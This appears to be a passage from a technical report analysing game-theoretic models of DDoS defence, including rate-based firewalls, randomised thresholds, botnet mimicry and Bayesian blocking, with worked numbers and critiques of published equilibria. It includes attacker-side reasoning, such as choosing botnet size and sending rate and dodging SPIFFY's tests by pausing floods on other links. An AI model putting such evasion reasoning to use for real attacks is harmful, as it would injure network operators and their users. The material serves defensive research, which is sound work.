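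It would be unfair to count this against the firewall model, since the filtering papers don't solve its hardest problem either, which is identifying the attackers. *Optimal Filtering for DDoS Attacks* also requires the victim to identify the undesired traffic first, by a mechanism the paper doesn't cover. The comparison suggests that an operator might spend money on detection. If a detector could reliably label even some of the fastest senders, the firewall could be more lenient to everyone else.

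### What the zero-sum assumption adds and hides

At a saddle point of a zero-sum game, a defender who plays M\* holds the attacker's payoff to at most V(m\*, M\*), whatever the attacker does. Spyridopoulos, Oikonomou and colleagues (2013) base a later zero-sum model on this guarantee in *A game theoretic defence framework against DoS/DDoS cyber attacks*. They derive a single optimal strategy for the defender that limits the attacker's payoff, and find that irrational attackers earn less than this limit.

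Khirwadkar (2011), in *Defense Against Network Attacks Using Game Theory*, considers it unrealistic to assume that a defence system and an attacker know each other's payoffs. A zero-sum model makes this assumption, because it sets the attacker's payoff equal to the defender's with the sign reversed. The objection is a serious one for any prediction of what the attacker will do. It is less serious for the guarantee, because M\* limits the defender's loss whatever the attacker wants, provided that V measures that loss accurately.

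V does not accurately measure the defender's loss, partly because it counts the attacker's spending as the defender's gain, as in the four-cell game. This does not affect the equilibrium. The botnet costs 220 whatever the midpoint, so counting that cost in the defender's payoff can't change which midpoint is best. The equilibria would be exactly the same if the attacker maximised damage minus cost and the defender minimised damage alone.

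Wu and colleagues also remark that there may be several equilibria. In a zero-sum game this is less of a problem than it sounds. Suppose (m₁, M₁) and (m₂, M₂) are both saddle points. The two conditions, applied to each in turn, give

V(m₁, M₁) ≤ V(m₁, M₂) ≤ V(m₂, M₂) ≤ V(m₂, M₁) ≤ V(m₁, M₁).

The chain of inequalities begins and ends with the same value, so all four values are equal. The defender can use either midpoint without knowing which equilibrium the attacker is playing.

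This no longer holds in general if the two sides value damage differently, which the word "non-zero-sum" in Wu and colleagues' abstract would allow. An attacker might care mostly about occupying bandwidth, and a defender about delivering traffic. If there are several equilibria, the defender might prepare for one while the attacker plays another, and the combination of their strategies need not be an equilibrium or protect either side. Separate payoffs are more realistic, but a defender who uses them needs some idea of what the attacker wants and some reason to expect one equilibrium over another.

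Because the defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, it also leaves out harm that the attacker didn't cause. If nobody attacks, there are no bots, the attacker's share of traffic is zero and hardly any users count as lost, so V stays close to zero at every midpoint. Yet a firewall with M = 0 would still discard 775 of the users' 1,200 Mbps. Kumar and Bhuyan keep the zero-sum form but replace the count of lost users with the share of legitimate demand that goes undelivered, which at least lowers the defender's payoff for such a firewall.

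## How the attacker chooses sending rate and botnet size

An attacker who wants to send 5,000 Mbps can use a few fast bots or many slow ones. A few fast bots cost little, but the firewall drops most of their traffic. Slower bots get a larger share through, but the attacker has to pay for more of them.

The figures below are again calculated from Wu and colleagues' formulas, with 20 users who each send 60 Mbps over a 2,000 Mbps link. The defender follows the repaired rule and can move the firewall's midpoint after an attack begins, until the filtered traffic just fills the link. The attacker would face a different problem if the midpoint were fixed.

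### Spreading the same attack over more machines

| Bots | Rate of each (Mbps) | Defender's midpoint (Mbps) | Users' delivered traffic (Mbps) | Further loss from one more bot (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 344 | 1,134 | 31 |
| 13 | 385 | 242 | 1,032 | 36 |
| 22 | 227 | 116 | 764 | 21 |
| 31 | 161 | 65 | 616 | 12 |
| 50 | 100 | 18 | 475 | 4 |
| about 83 | 60 | any | 387 | 0 |

With 10 bots, the attack barely works. Each bot sends so much faster than a user that the defender can filter the attack flows heavily and still pass 94% of user traffic. With more bots, each sending more slowly, the defender has to lower the firewall's midpoint to make the traffic fit, which also drops more user traffic. At about 83 bots, attack flows and user flows have the same rate and the firewall makes no difference.

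The attacker gains nothing by splitting the attack further if the defender responds sensibly, because switching the firewall off guarantees users 387 Mbps however many bots share the 5,000 Mbps. Against 250 bots sending 20 Mbps each, a defender who applied the rule mechanically would set the midpoint below zero and leave users with only 307 Mbps. The defender in this model knows that users average 60 Mbps, so a large number of flows at a third of that rate should suggest an attack.

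### The return on one more bot

The last column of the table comes from a short derivation. L is the 1,200 Mbps that users send, A is the 5,000 Mbps that the attack sends, and D is the user traffic delivered. When the link is exactly full, its capacity B carries D from users and B − D from bots.

In this drop function, the ratio of dropped to passed traffic for a flow of rate x is exp((x − M)/s), where s = B/β. In the example s is 100 Mbps. For users and bots respectively,

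(L − D)/D = exp((r_l − M)/s), and

(A − B + D)/(B − D) = exp((r_A − M)/s).

Dividing the second by the first removes the midpoint. Taking logarithms and putting A/m for r_A then gives

A/m = r_l + s · ln[ D(A − B + D) / ((L − D)(B − D)) ].

So each level of damage requires a particular botnet size. For D = 764 the formula gives 22 bots. For D = 387 the fraction inside the brackets is 1, so its logarithm is zero and each bot must send at the users' rate.

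Differentiating gives the user traffic that one more bot denies:

−dD/dm = (A/m²) / ( s · [1/D + 1/(L − D) + 1/(B − D) + 1/(A − B + D)] ).

Most of the decline comes from the numerator, which is roughly the amount by which each attack flow slows when one more bot shares the load. Adding an eleventh bot lets each of the other ten send 45 Mbps less, while adding a fifty-first lets each of the other fifty send only 2 Mbps less.

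Returns diminish only after about 13 bots, though. Up to that point, each additional bot does more harm than the one before, because the firewall can remove a very small botnet's flows with almost no effect on users. The attacker has to build a botnet beyond this size before the investment is worthwhile.

Suppose the attacker values every Mbps of denied user traffic equally, and each bot costs c in the same units. With m bots, the payoff is (L − D) − c·m. On the falling part of the curve, the attacker should keep adding bots until the next one would deny less than c.

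| Price of a bot, in Mbps of user traffic | Best number of bots | Users' delivered traffic (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20 | None | 1,200 |
| 19 | 24 | 722 |
| 12 | 31 | 616 |
| 5 | 48 | 484 |
| 2 | 73 | 405 |
| Below 1.5 | About 83 | 387 |

The number of bots jumps at the top of the table because the first few bots add little to the attack. No botnet denies more than about 20 Mbps per bot on average, so every attack loses money if the price per bot is higher than that. Just below that price, the attacker does best with 23 or 24 bots, and a handful of bots is not the best choice at any price.

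*Too Expensive to Attack* (2021) also assumes that cybercriminals quit once an attack costs more than it returns. In its simplified contest, one unit of defence can handle one bot, so the side with more units wins. In the firewall game, by contrast, the defender buys no extra equipment when the attacker goes from 22 bots to 50. The larger botnet does more harm only because its flows look more like legitimate ones.

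Under Wu and colleagues' weights, a bot costs 10 points. If 1,000 points stand for denying users all their traffic, that is 1% of 1,200 Mbps, which corresponds to the price of 12 in the table. At that price the attacker should use 31 bots rather than the 22 in the paper, because the repaired defender is stricter than the paper's and fast flows do badly against it.

### Why sending less can do more harm

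Keeping the attack's total at 5,000 Mbps is not always in the attacker's interest. With 22 bots, the attacker does more damage by sending about 158 Mbps from each instead of 227. The total falls to roughly 3,470 Mbps, but users get 727 Mbps instead of 764.

For a given midpoint, the amount of a bot's traffic that passes the firewall is x·(1 − F(x)), where x is the bot's sending rate. This amount rises with x at first, then falls as the firewall drops a larger share. Setting the derivative to zero shows that a bot gets x − s through at the peak. At that peak, each of the 22 bots sends 158 Mbps and gets 58 Mbps past the firewall.

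The same result sets a lower limit on the best rate. Since x − s must be positive, a bot that sends less than 100 Mbps always gets more traffic through by speeding up, whatever the midpoint. An attacker with 83 bots and no limit on total traffic would therefore send faster than the users' 60 Mbps. Its best rate would be about 120 Mbps per bot, which leaves users with 322 Mbps.

In this example, copying the users' sending rate is the attacker's best choice only when something limits total traffic. This is partly because the firewall's curve is gentle. A steeper curve would penalize sending slightly faster than users more heavily, so the attacker's best rate would be closer to theirs.

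Being able to choose the rate freely also makes small botnets more worthwhile for the attacker. The break-even price rises from about 20 to about 23 Mbps per bot, and the smallest botnet worth buying falls from about 23 to about 13 machines.

### The mimicry limit

Once bots send at the same rate as users, a defender might look at other behaviour, such as which pages a sender requests and how long it waits between them. In *Fool me if you can*, Yu, Guo and Stojmenovic (2015) model browsing on popular websites as a semi-Markov process, in which a visitor moves from page to page with certain probabilities and stays on each for a random time. But they find that a defender cannot use statistics to detect a botnet that imitates this behaviour if it has at least as many active bots as the site has active users.

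The condition is easy to meet on the example's link, which has only 20 users, but meeting it exactly, with 20 bots, does little damage. If each bot sends at the users' own rate of 60 Mbps, total traffic rises to 2,400 Mbps and users still get 1,000 of their 1,200 Mbps. At that rate, up to 13 bots are harmless because their combined 780 Mbps fits within the link's spare 800 Mbps. The attacker needs 47 bots to halve the users' traffic.

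The condition is much harder to meet on a popular site, since a page with 100,000 simultaneous visitors requires 100,000 simultaneously active bots. In an earlier paper, *Can we beat legitimate cyber behavior mimicking attacks from botnets?*, Yu and colleagues argue that botnet owners usually can't get enough active bots, so defenders can tell most imitations from a real rush of visitors. This shortage gives some protection to large sites but much less to a small shop with 50 customers online.

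The attacker also has to know the sending rate of the users it imitates. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Bandwidth Attacks and Statistical Defenses* (Snyder, Sundaram and Thakur) models a rational attacker with limited resources and limited knowledge of traffic patterns. In the firewall example, an attacker who wrongly believed that users send 100 Mbps would spread the 5,000 Mbps over only 50 bots, leaving users with 88 Mbps more than perfect imitation would.

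### Making imitation expensive

The defender can sometimes change how many bots a successful attack needs, though not the market price of a bot. Kang, Gligor and Sekar (2016), in *SPIFFY*, describe a way to change the number needed for attacks on the large links inside an internet provider's network. They assume that cost is proportional to the number of bots, so an attacker trying to save money uses each bot's full upload bandwidth.

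During an attack, the provider reroutes traffic to temporarily give senders on the congested link more bandwidth, ideally several times more. Real users' programs, which the congestion had slowed, then send faster. A bot that was already using its full upload capacity can't. To pass this test when bandwidth expands tenfold, a bot would have to send at a tenth of its capacity beforehand, so the attacker would need ten times as many machines to send the same amount of traffic.

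On a small test network, the attacker needed 80 bots to reach its goal against this defence, about ten times the number needed without it. Tripling the available bandwidth alone raised the number needed to only 31. Real networks have less room to expand. In simulations of five large providers, Kang and colleagues found that the providers could raise bandwidth by a factor of only two or three at once, so a provider would have to test senders in random batches over roughly four to ten rounds.

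This adds information that Wu and colleagues' firewall lacks, because a user and a bot that send at the same rate may respond differently when the congestion eases. But an attacker with several targets can avoid much of the extra cost. Each bot floods ten links, using a tenth of its capacity on each, and when one link runs a test, the bot pauses the other nine attacks and speeds up on that link. The defence then catches the bot only if two links test it at the same time, either by chance or because their operators coordinate.

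A defender can also make the attacker need more bots by blocking each one sooner. In *Modeling Human Behavior for Defense against Flash-Crowd Attacks*, Oikonomou and Mirkovic (2009) study bots that send valid page requests slowly enough to look harmless. They assume that bringing down a web server takes 1,000 requests a second, so a ten-minute attack needs 600,000 requests. One of their detectors learns which links people usually follow and flags visitors who take unlikely routes. In tests on a real site's logs with simulated bots added, the detector needed at most 48 requests to identify each bot it caught. If a bot can make at most 47 requests before the server blocks it, the attacker needs about 12,700 bots for the ten-minute attack.

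In tests, an attacker needed at least 25,000 bots to succeed against their detector based on the timing of requests. They also propose adding decoy links that people can't see but a program might follow. If half the objects on every page were decoys, a bot would make two requests on average before hitting one, and the attack would take 300,000 bots. This figure comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that bots can't learn to recognise the decoys. *Defending web servers against flash crowd attacks* reports a system of this kind, called FRADE, that identified both simple and sophisticated bots within seconds on three web servers.

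In the firewall game, the attacker buys each bot once and can use it for the whole attack. If the defender keeps blocking bots, the attacker has to keep replacing them, so the cost grows with the length of the attack. A price per bot that is trivial for a ten-minute flood might then be prohibitive for a week-long one.

### What a bot costs

Kang and colleagues estimate that enough bots to flood a 10 Gbps link cost $920 on average, and could cost as little as $80. They assume that each bot uploads 1 Mbps, so the attacker needs 10,000 bots, at an average of about nine cents each. The prices come from a 2011 study of the market for infected computers and are far too old to use as current figures, but they are useful for testing the weights in Wu and colleagues' example.

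If a bot costs nine cents and that is 1% of the value of a complete outage, the attacker values the outage at $9, and hardly anyone would attack for so little. With the 5,000 Mbps total, an attacker who valued the outage above about $73 would do best to buy all 83 bots, which would make the firewall useless. For an attacker who valued the outage at $1,000, a botnet of 31 would be the best choice only if bots cost $10 each.

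These machines are also much slower than a 60 Mbps user. Each sends 1 Mbps, so the attacker needs 5,000 of them to send 5,000 Mbps, at an average cost of $460. This attacker cannot choose between a few fast bots and many slow ones, and the rate-based firewall would penalise users more than bots from the start. The trade-off in the model exists only if the attacker can get machines, such as rented servers or devices on fast connections, that send faster than legitimate users.

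### What a cap on the attacker's payoff guarantees

In Wu and colleagues' model, the attacker chooses one number, and every bot sends at the same rate. Spyridopoulos and colleagues give the attacker more options in a one-shot zero-sum game, in which each side chooses once. They vary the cost of the attack, the number of attacking machines, and the probability distribution of malicious traffic, including its parameters.

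How the attacker divides traffic among the bots can matter even when the total is fixed. In the firewall example, 22 bots sending at equal rates leave users with 764 Mbps. Suppose instead that 21 of them sent 160 Mbps each and the last sent the remaining 1,640 Mbps. The firewall would discard nearly all of the fast flow, but the other 21 would do more damage at their new, lower rate, and users would get 743 Mbps.

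Their single optimal defence caps the attacker's payoff across all these options. They then ran simulations in ns2, a packet-level network simulator, with the same parameters as their equations, and the results agreed, which they call preliminary validation. This is a reasonable check that the equations describe the simulated network, but it can't show whether real attackers have the costs and options assumed in the model.

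Irrational attackers earn less than the cap, but they can still do more harm than a rational attacker. If the payoff is damage minus the cost of the bots, a low payoff can mean that the attacker did little damage, or did a lot of damage but spent too much on bots. In the firewall example, at a cost of 12 Mbps per bot, the rational attacker uses 31 bots, denies users 584 Mbps and earns 212. An attacker who ignores the cost and uses 83 bots denies users 812 Mbps and earns about −184.

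Capping the attacker's payoff at v limits damage only to v + c·m. For 31 bots, this is the 584 Mbps already calculated. For 83 bots, it is 1,208 Mbps, which is more than the users send, so the cap doesn't guarantee that any of their traffic gets through. A defender worried about attackers with money to waste needs a limit on the damage itself, without subtracting the attacker's spending, for each botnet size the attacker could afford.

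How much this matters depends on how common such attackers are. Kang and colleagues believe that most attackers on network links are sensitive to cost, citing the popularity of amplification attacks, which are cheap and hard to trace. This is fairly weak evidence, because attackers who choose a cheap method when one works might still pay for a more expensive one if the cheap methods stopped working. Kang and colleagues exclude state-sponsored attackers from their guarantee and recommend that internet providers cooperate against them, which is more expensive and harder to arrange.

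The cap doesn't require both sides to value damage equally. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) includes games in which the defender's loss is a fixed multiple of the attacker's gain. In all the numerical checks of these games, the attacker's payoff in a mixed equilibrium equalled its minimax value, the lowest payoff the defender can hold the attacker to when the attacker makes the best possible reply. If the multiple varies, for instance because the attacker cares about lost sales and the defender about emergency calls, limiting the attacker's gain no longer limits the defender's loss in the same way.

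The cap also covers only the attacks in the model. Spyridopoulos and colleagues derive it for their set of traffic distributions, so it doesn't automatically apply to an attacker who changes source addresses with every packet, or who watches the firewall and changes the sending rate during the attack.

The cap depends on the price of a bot, which the defender has to estimate. In the firewall example, a defender who believes the price is 12 Mbps expects the attacker to earn at most 212. If the price is actually 2 Mbps and the defender follows the same rule, the attacker's best botnet has 73 machines and earns about 649.

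## Fixed thresholds, and why the defender may have to randomise

The firewall in Wu and colleagues' model drops a gradually rising share of each flow, whereas Kumar and Bhuyan use a hard threshold, τ. Flows at or below τ pass untouched, those between τ and 1.25τ go to a honeypot (a decoy server where the defender can study suspicious traffic), and the firewall drops anything faster. Both users and attackers can understand a rule like this and keep within it.

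### The threshold and the reported equilibrium

With N flows on a link of capacity B, of which b per cent is currently free, Kumar and Bhuyan set

τ = (B/N) · (1 − 1/b).

Each flow may therefore use slightly less than an equal share of the link. In the paper's example, the capacity is 1,000. With 20 flows, τ is 49.5 when the link is empty, 47.5 when a fifth of it is free and 41.7 when 6% is free. When less than 1% is free, the formula gives a negative number, so the firewall would block everybody, which is what the attacker wanted. The link would then empty, τ would rise back to nearly 50, and the flood would return.

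The game is zero-sum. Damage is 0.6 times the fraction of the link that attack traffic occupies, plus 0.4 times the fraction of users' traffic that fails to arrive. The attacker's payoff is this damage minus 0.02 per bot, and minus a further 0.0002 if the honeypot exposes a flow.

Ten users send at rates between 35 and 45, for a total of 410, and ten bots start at rates between 46 and 68. Kumar and Bhuyan report an equilibrium in which the attacker uses 12 bots, each sending at a rate of 43.18, the defender sets τ at 47.5, and the attacker's payoff is 0.4205.

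### Checking the equilibrium

Calculations from the printed formulas don't support this result. Twelve bots at 43.18 send 518, so the total with users is 928 on a link that can carry 1,000. Every flow is below the threshold, and no user loses a packet because the link isn't congested, although the attacker has paid for 12 bots. Even the ten bots at their starting rates would bring the total to only 960.

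The attacker's payoff at this point is 0.6 × 0.518 − 12 × 0.02, or about 0.07. Kumar and Bhuyan also treat attack rates as draws from a Poisson distribution, which would put about a quarter of the bots above the threshold and make the payoff slightly negative. Neither calculation gives the reported 0.4205. They also report a payoff of about −0.25 for the original ten bots when τ is 47.5, which is impossible under the formula. Ten bots subtract 0.2, the penalty is negligible, and damage can't be negative, so the payoff can't be much below −0.2.

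The two rates in the equilibrium seem to assume different numbers of flows. With a fifth of the link free, the threshold formula gives 47.5 for 20 flows and 43.18 for 22. Apparently only the attacker has adjusted to the two extra bots.

Neither choice is a best reply to the other. If τ stays at 47.5, the attacker can raise each bot's rate to 47.5 and increase the attack's payoff from 0.07 to 0.10. Adding bots would also increase this payoff, up to a total of about 17 bots, if an overloaded link drops the same fraction of every flow.

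The defender can do even better by lowering τ to 43, which stops all 12 bots. This also sends the three users with a rate of 45 to the honeypot, and so loses a third of legitimate traffic, but the damage falls from 0.311 to 0.132.

### The chase

The attacker would answer a threshold of 43 by slowing the bots to 43. If the botnet stays at 12 machines, so that its cost doesn't change, and rates and thresholds are whole numbers, the defender has two sensible replies to any bot rate up to 45. The defender can set the threshold just below that rate, or set it at 45 and let every user through along with the bots.

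| Rate of each bot | Damage with the threshold just below that rate | Damage with the threshold at 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.132 | 0.324 |
| 44 | 0.132 | 0.317 |
| 43 | 0.174 | 0.310 |
| 42 | 0.174 | 0.302 |
| 41 | 0.174 | 0.295 |
| 40 | 0.291 | 0.288 |

The defender keeps lowering the threshold as the bots slow down, until the bots reach 40. Three users also send at that rate, so stopping the bots there would mean blocking seven of the ten users, and letting everyone through becomes slightly better. The defender then raises the threshold back to 45, the attacker speeds up to 45, and the cycle repeats.

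With 12 bots, the game has no equilibrium in fixed choices. Whatever threshold the defender sets, the bots do the most damage by sending exactly at it. The defender then always does better by lowering the threshold to just below that rate, because it gains more from stopping 12 bots than it loses by blocking the users who happen to send at the same rate.

A defender who counts only delivered user traffic would have no reason to chase 12 bots, because with the threshold at 45, total traffic is at most 950 and users lose nothing. With a larger botnet, this defender does face a chase. Suppose 30 bots send at 45. Users receive 233 of their 410 if the firewall lets everyone through, and 275 if the threshold is just below 45. If the bots then slow to 43, users get only 176. Lowering the threshold again to block them would raise that to 232, but raising it back to 45 would give 241, so the defender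 raises it.

### Ending the chase with a random threshold

If the defender picks the threshold at random for each attack, the attacker can't know what rate would fall just below it. With a limited list of possible rates and thresholds, the game is finite, and John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* uses the same theorem for a game about where to place network sensors. In its example, no pair of fixed choices is stable, but there is an equilibrium in which the defender tosses a coin to choose between two sensor layouts and the attacker doesn't randomise.

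In the 12-bot game, both sides randomise. The defender must make every rate the bots use equally rewarding. A bot that gets through does damage in proportion to its rate, so its chance of getting through must be inversely proportional to its rate. In the equilibrium, a bot sending at rate r gets through with probability 39/r, where r is 39, 40, 43 or 45.

The attacker has to make the defender indifferent between thresholds. When the defender lowers the threshold past some rate x, each user and any bot sending at that rate loses x of traffic. The x cancels, so the probability that the bots send at x depends only on how many users send at x. It is 13.6% for each such user, and the remaining probability goes on the lowest rate in use.

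| Rate or threshold | Users at this rate | Chance that bots use this rate | Chance that the defender sets this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3 | 40.7% | 86.7% |
| 43 | 1 | 13.6% | 4.0% |
| 40 | 3 | 40.7% | 6.8% |
| 39 | 1 | 5.1% | 2.5% |

So the bots copy the pattern of the faster users, and the defender is usually lenient and occasionally strict. Average damage is 0.305. The best fixed threshold, 45, would allow 0.324 once the attacker knew it, so randomising reduces damage by about 6%.

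That saving is small, and users lose 6% of their traffic under the random threshold, compared with none under a fixed threshold of 45. The defender does better by randomising only because the payoff counts attack traffic as harm even when it displaces no user traffic.

### Which thresholds to mix

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) solves a general version of this problem. The defender faces someone who is an attacker with probability p and an ordinary user otherwise. Ordinary users behave at random, following a distribution that both sides know. The attacker chooses a behaviour v, such as a sending rate, and gains a reward R(v), minus a penalty c_d if the defender classifies the behaviour as an attack. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus c_fa for every user wrongly flagged.

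With 20 possible behaviours, the defender could choose to flag any of over a million combinations. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only 21 of them, those that flag every behaviour whose reward to the attacker is above some threshold. This is because payoffs depend only on how likely the defender is to flag each behaviour, and in equilibrium this likelihood never falls as the reward rises.

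Number the behaviours by increasing reward, r₁, r₂ and so on. Except at the ends of the range in use, where the remaining probability goes, the equilibrium has a simple form:

- The defender sets the threshold at rᵢ with probability (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c_d.
- The attacker chooses rᵢ with probability ((1 − p)/p) · (c_fa/c_d) · P(rᵢ), where P(rᵢ) is the share of users who behave that way.

In an invented example, flows are slow, medium or fast, and give an attacker a reward of 1, 2 or 3 respectively. One arrival in four is an attacker, and the rest are users. Of the users, 60% are slow, 30% medium and 10% fast. An attacker loses 4 if caught, and the defender loses 2 for each false alarm.

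The attacker must earn the same from every speed. If the defender never flags slow flows, a slow attack earns 1. A medium attack earns 2 minus 4 times the chance of being flagged, so that chance must be 1/4 for it to earn 1 as well. The chance of flagging a fast attack must be 1/2. The defender achieves this by flagging both medium and fast flows a quarter of the time, only fast flows another quarter, and nothing the other half.

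The defender's expected gain from flagging medium flows must equal the expected loss. Per attacker, the expected loss from false alarms is 3 × 2 × 0.3 = 1.8, and catching the attacker is worth 4, so the attacker must choose medium with probability 1.8/4 = 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.15 for fast, which leaves 0.40 for slow. The defender has no reason to flag slow flows as well, because the expected gain would be 1.6 and the expected loss 3.6.

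The defender's average loss is 1.75 per attacker. If the attacker knew the rule, the best fixed threshold would be one that flags only fast flows. The attacker would then always send at medium speed, and the defender would lose 2.6.

The firewall lets fast flows through half the time, even though few users send fast. If it always stopped them, attackers would never send fast, and every fast flow it stopped would be legitimate.

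The result applies to floods only if the attacker keeps the reward even when caught, as this game assumes. That assumption fits a defence that needs a minute of traffic to identify a bot, because the flood does its damage during that minute, but it doesn't fit Kumar and Bhuyan's firewall, which stops a fast flow before it reaches the link. Dritsoula and colleagues make the same point about spam, where the spammer gains nothing if a filter removes the message before anyone reads it. This is why the chance of getting through is inversely proportional to the rate in the 12-bot game, while the chance of being flagged rises linearly with the reward in this one.

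### How much randomising saves

In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný estimate the saving using detection curves from a real intrusion detection system, which show the share of attacks caught at each false-alarm rate. In their running example, an attacker guessing passwords chooses how many to try per second, and the defender chooses how many attempts per second trigger an inspection. If the limit is fixed, the attacker has an incentive to guess at a rate just below it.

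Across 34 of these curves, randomising in the Nash equilibrium cut the defender's loss by an average of 9% compared with the best fixed threshold, with reductions ranging from 0.5% to 14%. The average reduction was 15% when the defender could publish the probabilities in advance and stick to them. On the password curve, the published mix used the most economical threshold 54% of the time, and used strict thresholds often enough to make the attacker guess at less than half the speed.

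Lisý and colleagues chose the costs and rewards themselves and calculated how the attacker would behave, so these percentages are rough guides. They found that alternating between just two thresholds brings a substantial part of the benefit of randomising.

### Randomising what the filter measures

A threshold on each sender's rate is of little use if the attacker keeps changing source addresses. Snyder and colleagues model a defender who sorts traffic into large groups by source address, for instance by region, and compares each group's share of the total with its usual share. If a group has grown suspiciously, the filter sends its traffic for slower, closer checks rather than dropping it.

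The attacker uses fake addresses and knows each group's usual share of traffic for only one way of grouping addresses. It can add traffic in those proportions, so the shares under that grouping don't change. But it spreads the fake addresses evenly within each group, while real traffic is uneven, so a defender who groups the addresses differently may see a shift.

Their paper gives a site's usual traffic shares under two possible groupings, which could be region and network. If attack traffic equals normal traffic, then by their formulas an attacker who matches the regional pattern shifts the network shares by 0.02 in total, and one who matches the network pattern shifts the regional shares by 0.10. The defender wants to watch whichever grouping the attacker has not matched, and the attacker wants to match whichever one the defender watches, so again no fixed pair of choices is stable. In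 equilibrium the defender watches networks five times out of six and regions the rest of the time, and the average shift it sees is about 0.017 whichever pattern the attacker matches.

A shift that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The defender would notice that the site's traffic had doubled but learn little about which half came from the attack.

Snyder and colleagues didn't solve for the equilibrium, arguing that this would require both sides to know the complete traffic pattern. Instead, they simulated four kinds of attacker on randomly generated traffic. Attackers who put all their traffic in one group were the most exposed. Those who matched each group's usual share of traffic hid well, but so did those who spread traffic at random, perhaps partly because the test traffic was also random. If real traffic were spread over addresses in the same way as the fake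 addresses, an attacker who matched one grouping would be invisible in all of them.

### Users and unpredictable blocking

Under the random threshold in the 12-bot game, the firewall would put a user who sends at 45 in the honeypot 13% of the time, and the user could not find out why. Two customers with identical traffic could get different treatment on different days. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, note that the law sometimes forbids this, for instance by requiring the same outcome for applicants with identical features. A network operator may have more freedom to randomise than a university, but it would still have to handle complaints from affected customers.

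The firewall could randomise separately for every packet, as the smooth drop function of Wu and colleagues in effect does. This would make the treatment steadier, but the user at 45 would then lose 13% of packets all the time. That loss would slow a TCP connection sharply, which could well be worse than an occasional interruption.

Attackers can find a predictable threshold, and keeping it secret gives little protection against a botnet. Twelve bots sending at twelve different rates could locate a fixed threshold to within a few units in one attempt. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) compares secret fixed rules with openly random ones, using decision trees on three sets of tabular data. A secret fixed rule can do better when the people trying to game it act alone, but it loses this advantage once they pool a few observations, as bots do by design.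 A random rule keeps its advantage because its odds are already public and there is nothing else to discover.

Randomising works only if the defender draws a new threshold before the attacker can use what it has learned about the current one. Geary and Gouk draw a new rule for every decision. If a firewall kept the same random threshold for a whole day, an attack lasting ten minutes would face a fixed threshold.

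The defender also has to keep randomising when it no longer seems necessary. Suppose the published odds persuade attackers to send slowly or stay away. The network is now quiet, but customers are complaining about random blocks. The operator would do better in the short run by returning to a fixed threshold. Braverman and Garg prove that, in a simple setting, whenever an announced random rule beats every fixed one, the decision-maker can gain by abandoning it after people have adjusted. They suggest relying on noisy measurements instead, since it is easier to commit to having less information than to ignoring it. For a firewall, that could mean estimating each flow's rate from a small random sample of its packets and applying a fixed threshold to the estimate.

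An operator can give users some certainty and still randomise the threshold. In the 12-bot game the defender never blocks a flow at 39 or below, so it could publish 39 as a safe rate and randomise only above it. Publishing the rate doesn't help the attacker, because a bot sending at 39 does no more damage on average than one sending at 45. Users who need reliability could slow down to 39, and others could send faster and risk being blocked.

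Web standards are moving towards published limits of this kind. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) proposes a standard way for a server to tell clients how many requests they have left, so that they can slow down before the server blocks them. The draft warns against revealing capacity figures that would help someone overload the server. It also lets a server lower the limit during an attack and throttle clients who have stayed within it.

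## Sender types and beliefs: the Bayesian version of the game

In the firewall games so far, the defender sorts flows by rate without estimating the chance that a particular sender is a bot. The Bayesian version adds that estimate. Each sender has a private type, bot or user, and the defender blocks a flow if the probability that it comes from a bot is high enough. That probability depends on how bots behave, and bots choose their behaviour taking the firewall into account, so a modeller has to solve for the bots' behaviour and the defender's blocking rule together.

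### One sender and one firewall

The following invented game is small enough to solve by hand. The sender is a bot with probability p and a user otherwise. Users always send slowly. A bot can send slowly, send fast or stay quiet. The firewall always blocks fast flows, so the defender only decides whether to block slow ones. Attacking reduces a bot's payoff by 1. A slow attack that gets through adds 3 to the bot's payoff and reduces the defender's by 3. Blocking a user reduces the defender's payoff by 5.

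| Who sent the slow flow | Firewall passes it | Firewall blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| A user | Nobody loses anything | Defender loses 5 |
| A bot | Defender loses 3, bot earns 3 − 1 = 2 | Bot loses 1 |

A fast attack costs 1 and never gets through, so no bot sends fast.

Suppose that every bot attacks slowly. The chance that a slow flow comes from a bot is then p. The defender loses 3p on average by passing the flow and 5(1 − p) by blocking it, so passing loses less whenever p is below 5/8 (0.625). This includes p = 0.6, where the defender knows that most slow flows are attacks. Below this threshold, the firewall passes every slow flow, each bot earns 2, and neither side has a reason to change.

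At p = 0.8 this no longer works. If every bot attacked, the firewall would block slow flows and each bot would lose 1. The bots would then stay quiet, only users would be sending, the firewall would go back to passing slow flows, and the bots would return. The only equilibrium is a random one. Let a be the probability that a bot attacks and y the probability that the firewall passes a slow flow. The defender must be indifferent between passing and blocking, and a bot between attacking and staying quiet:

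3 × 0.8a = 5 × 0.2, which gives a = 5/12, and

3y − 1 = 0, which gives y = 1/3.

So five bots in twelve attack, and the firewall passes one slow flow in three.

| Probability that the sender is a bot | Bots that attack | Slow flows that the firewall passes | Chance that a slow flow is an attack | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1.8 |
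| 0.7 | 71% | 33% | 62.5% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 42% | 33% | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 33% | 62.5% | 0.5 |

Users are unaffected until p reaches 0.625, but beyond that point the firewall turns away two thirds of them. The loss in the last column falls because it is an average over all senders, including bots that stay quiet, and fewer of those senders are users. The loss per user is still 5 in each of the last three rows, the same as if the firewall blocked everyone.

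### When to block

The defender's side of this calculation works for any costs. Block a flow when

Blocking traffic has a lower expected loss than passing it when

(chance that it comes from a bot) / (chance that it comes from a user) > (loss from blocking a user) / (loss from passing a bot).

The left side is the posterior odds, or the odds after the defender has seen how the sender behaves. Here the right side is 5/3. For a hospital's appointment page, blocking a patient might be ten times as bad as letting a bot through. The firewall should then block a sender only if the probability that it is a bot is at least 91%.

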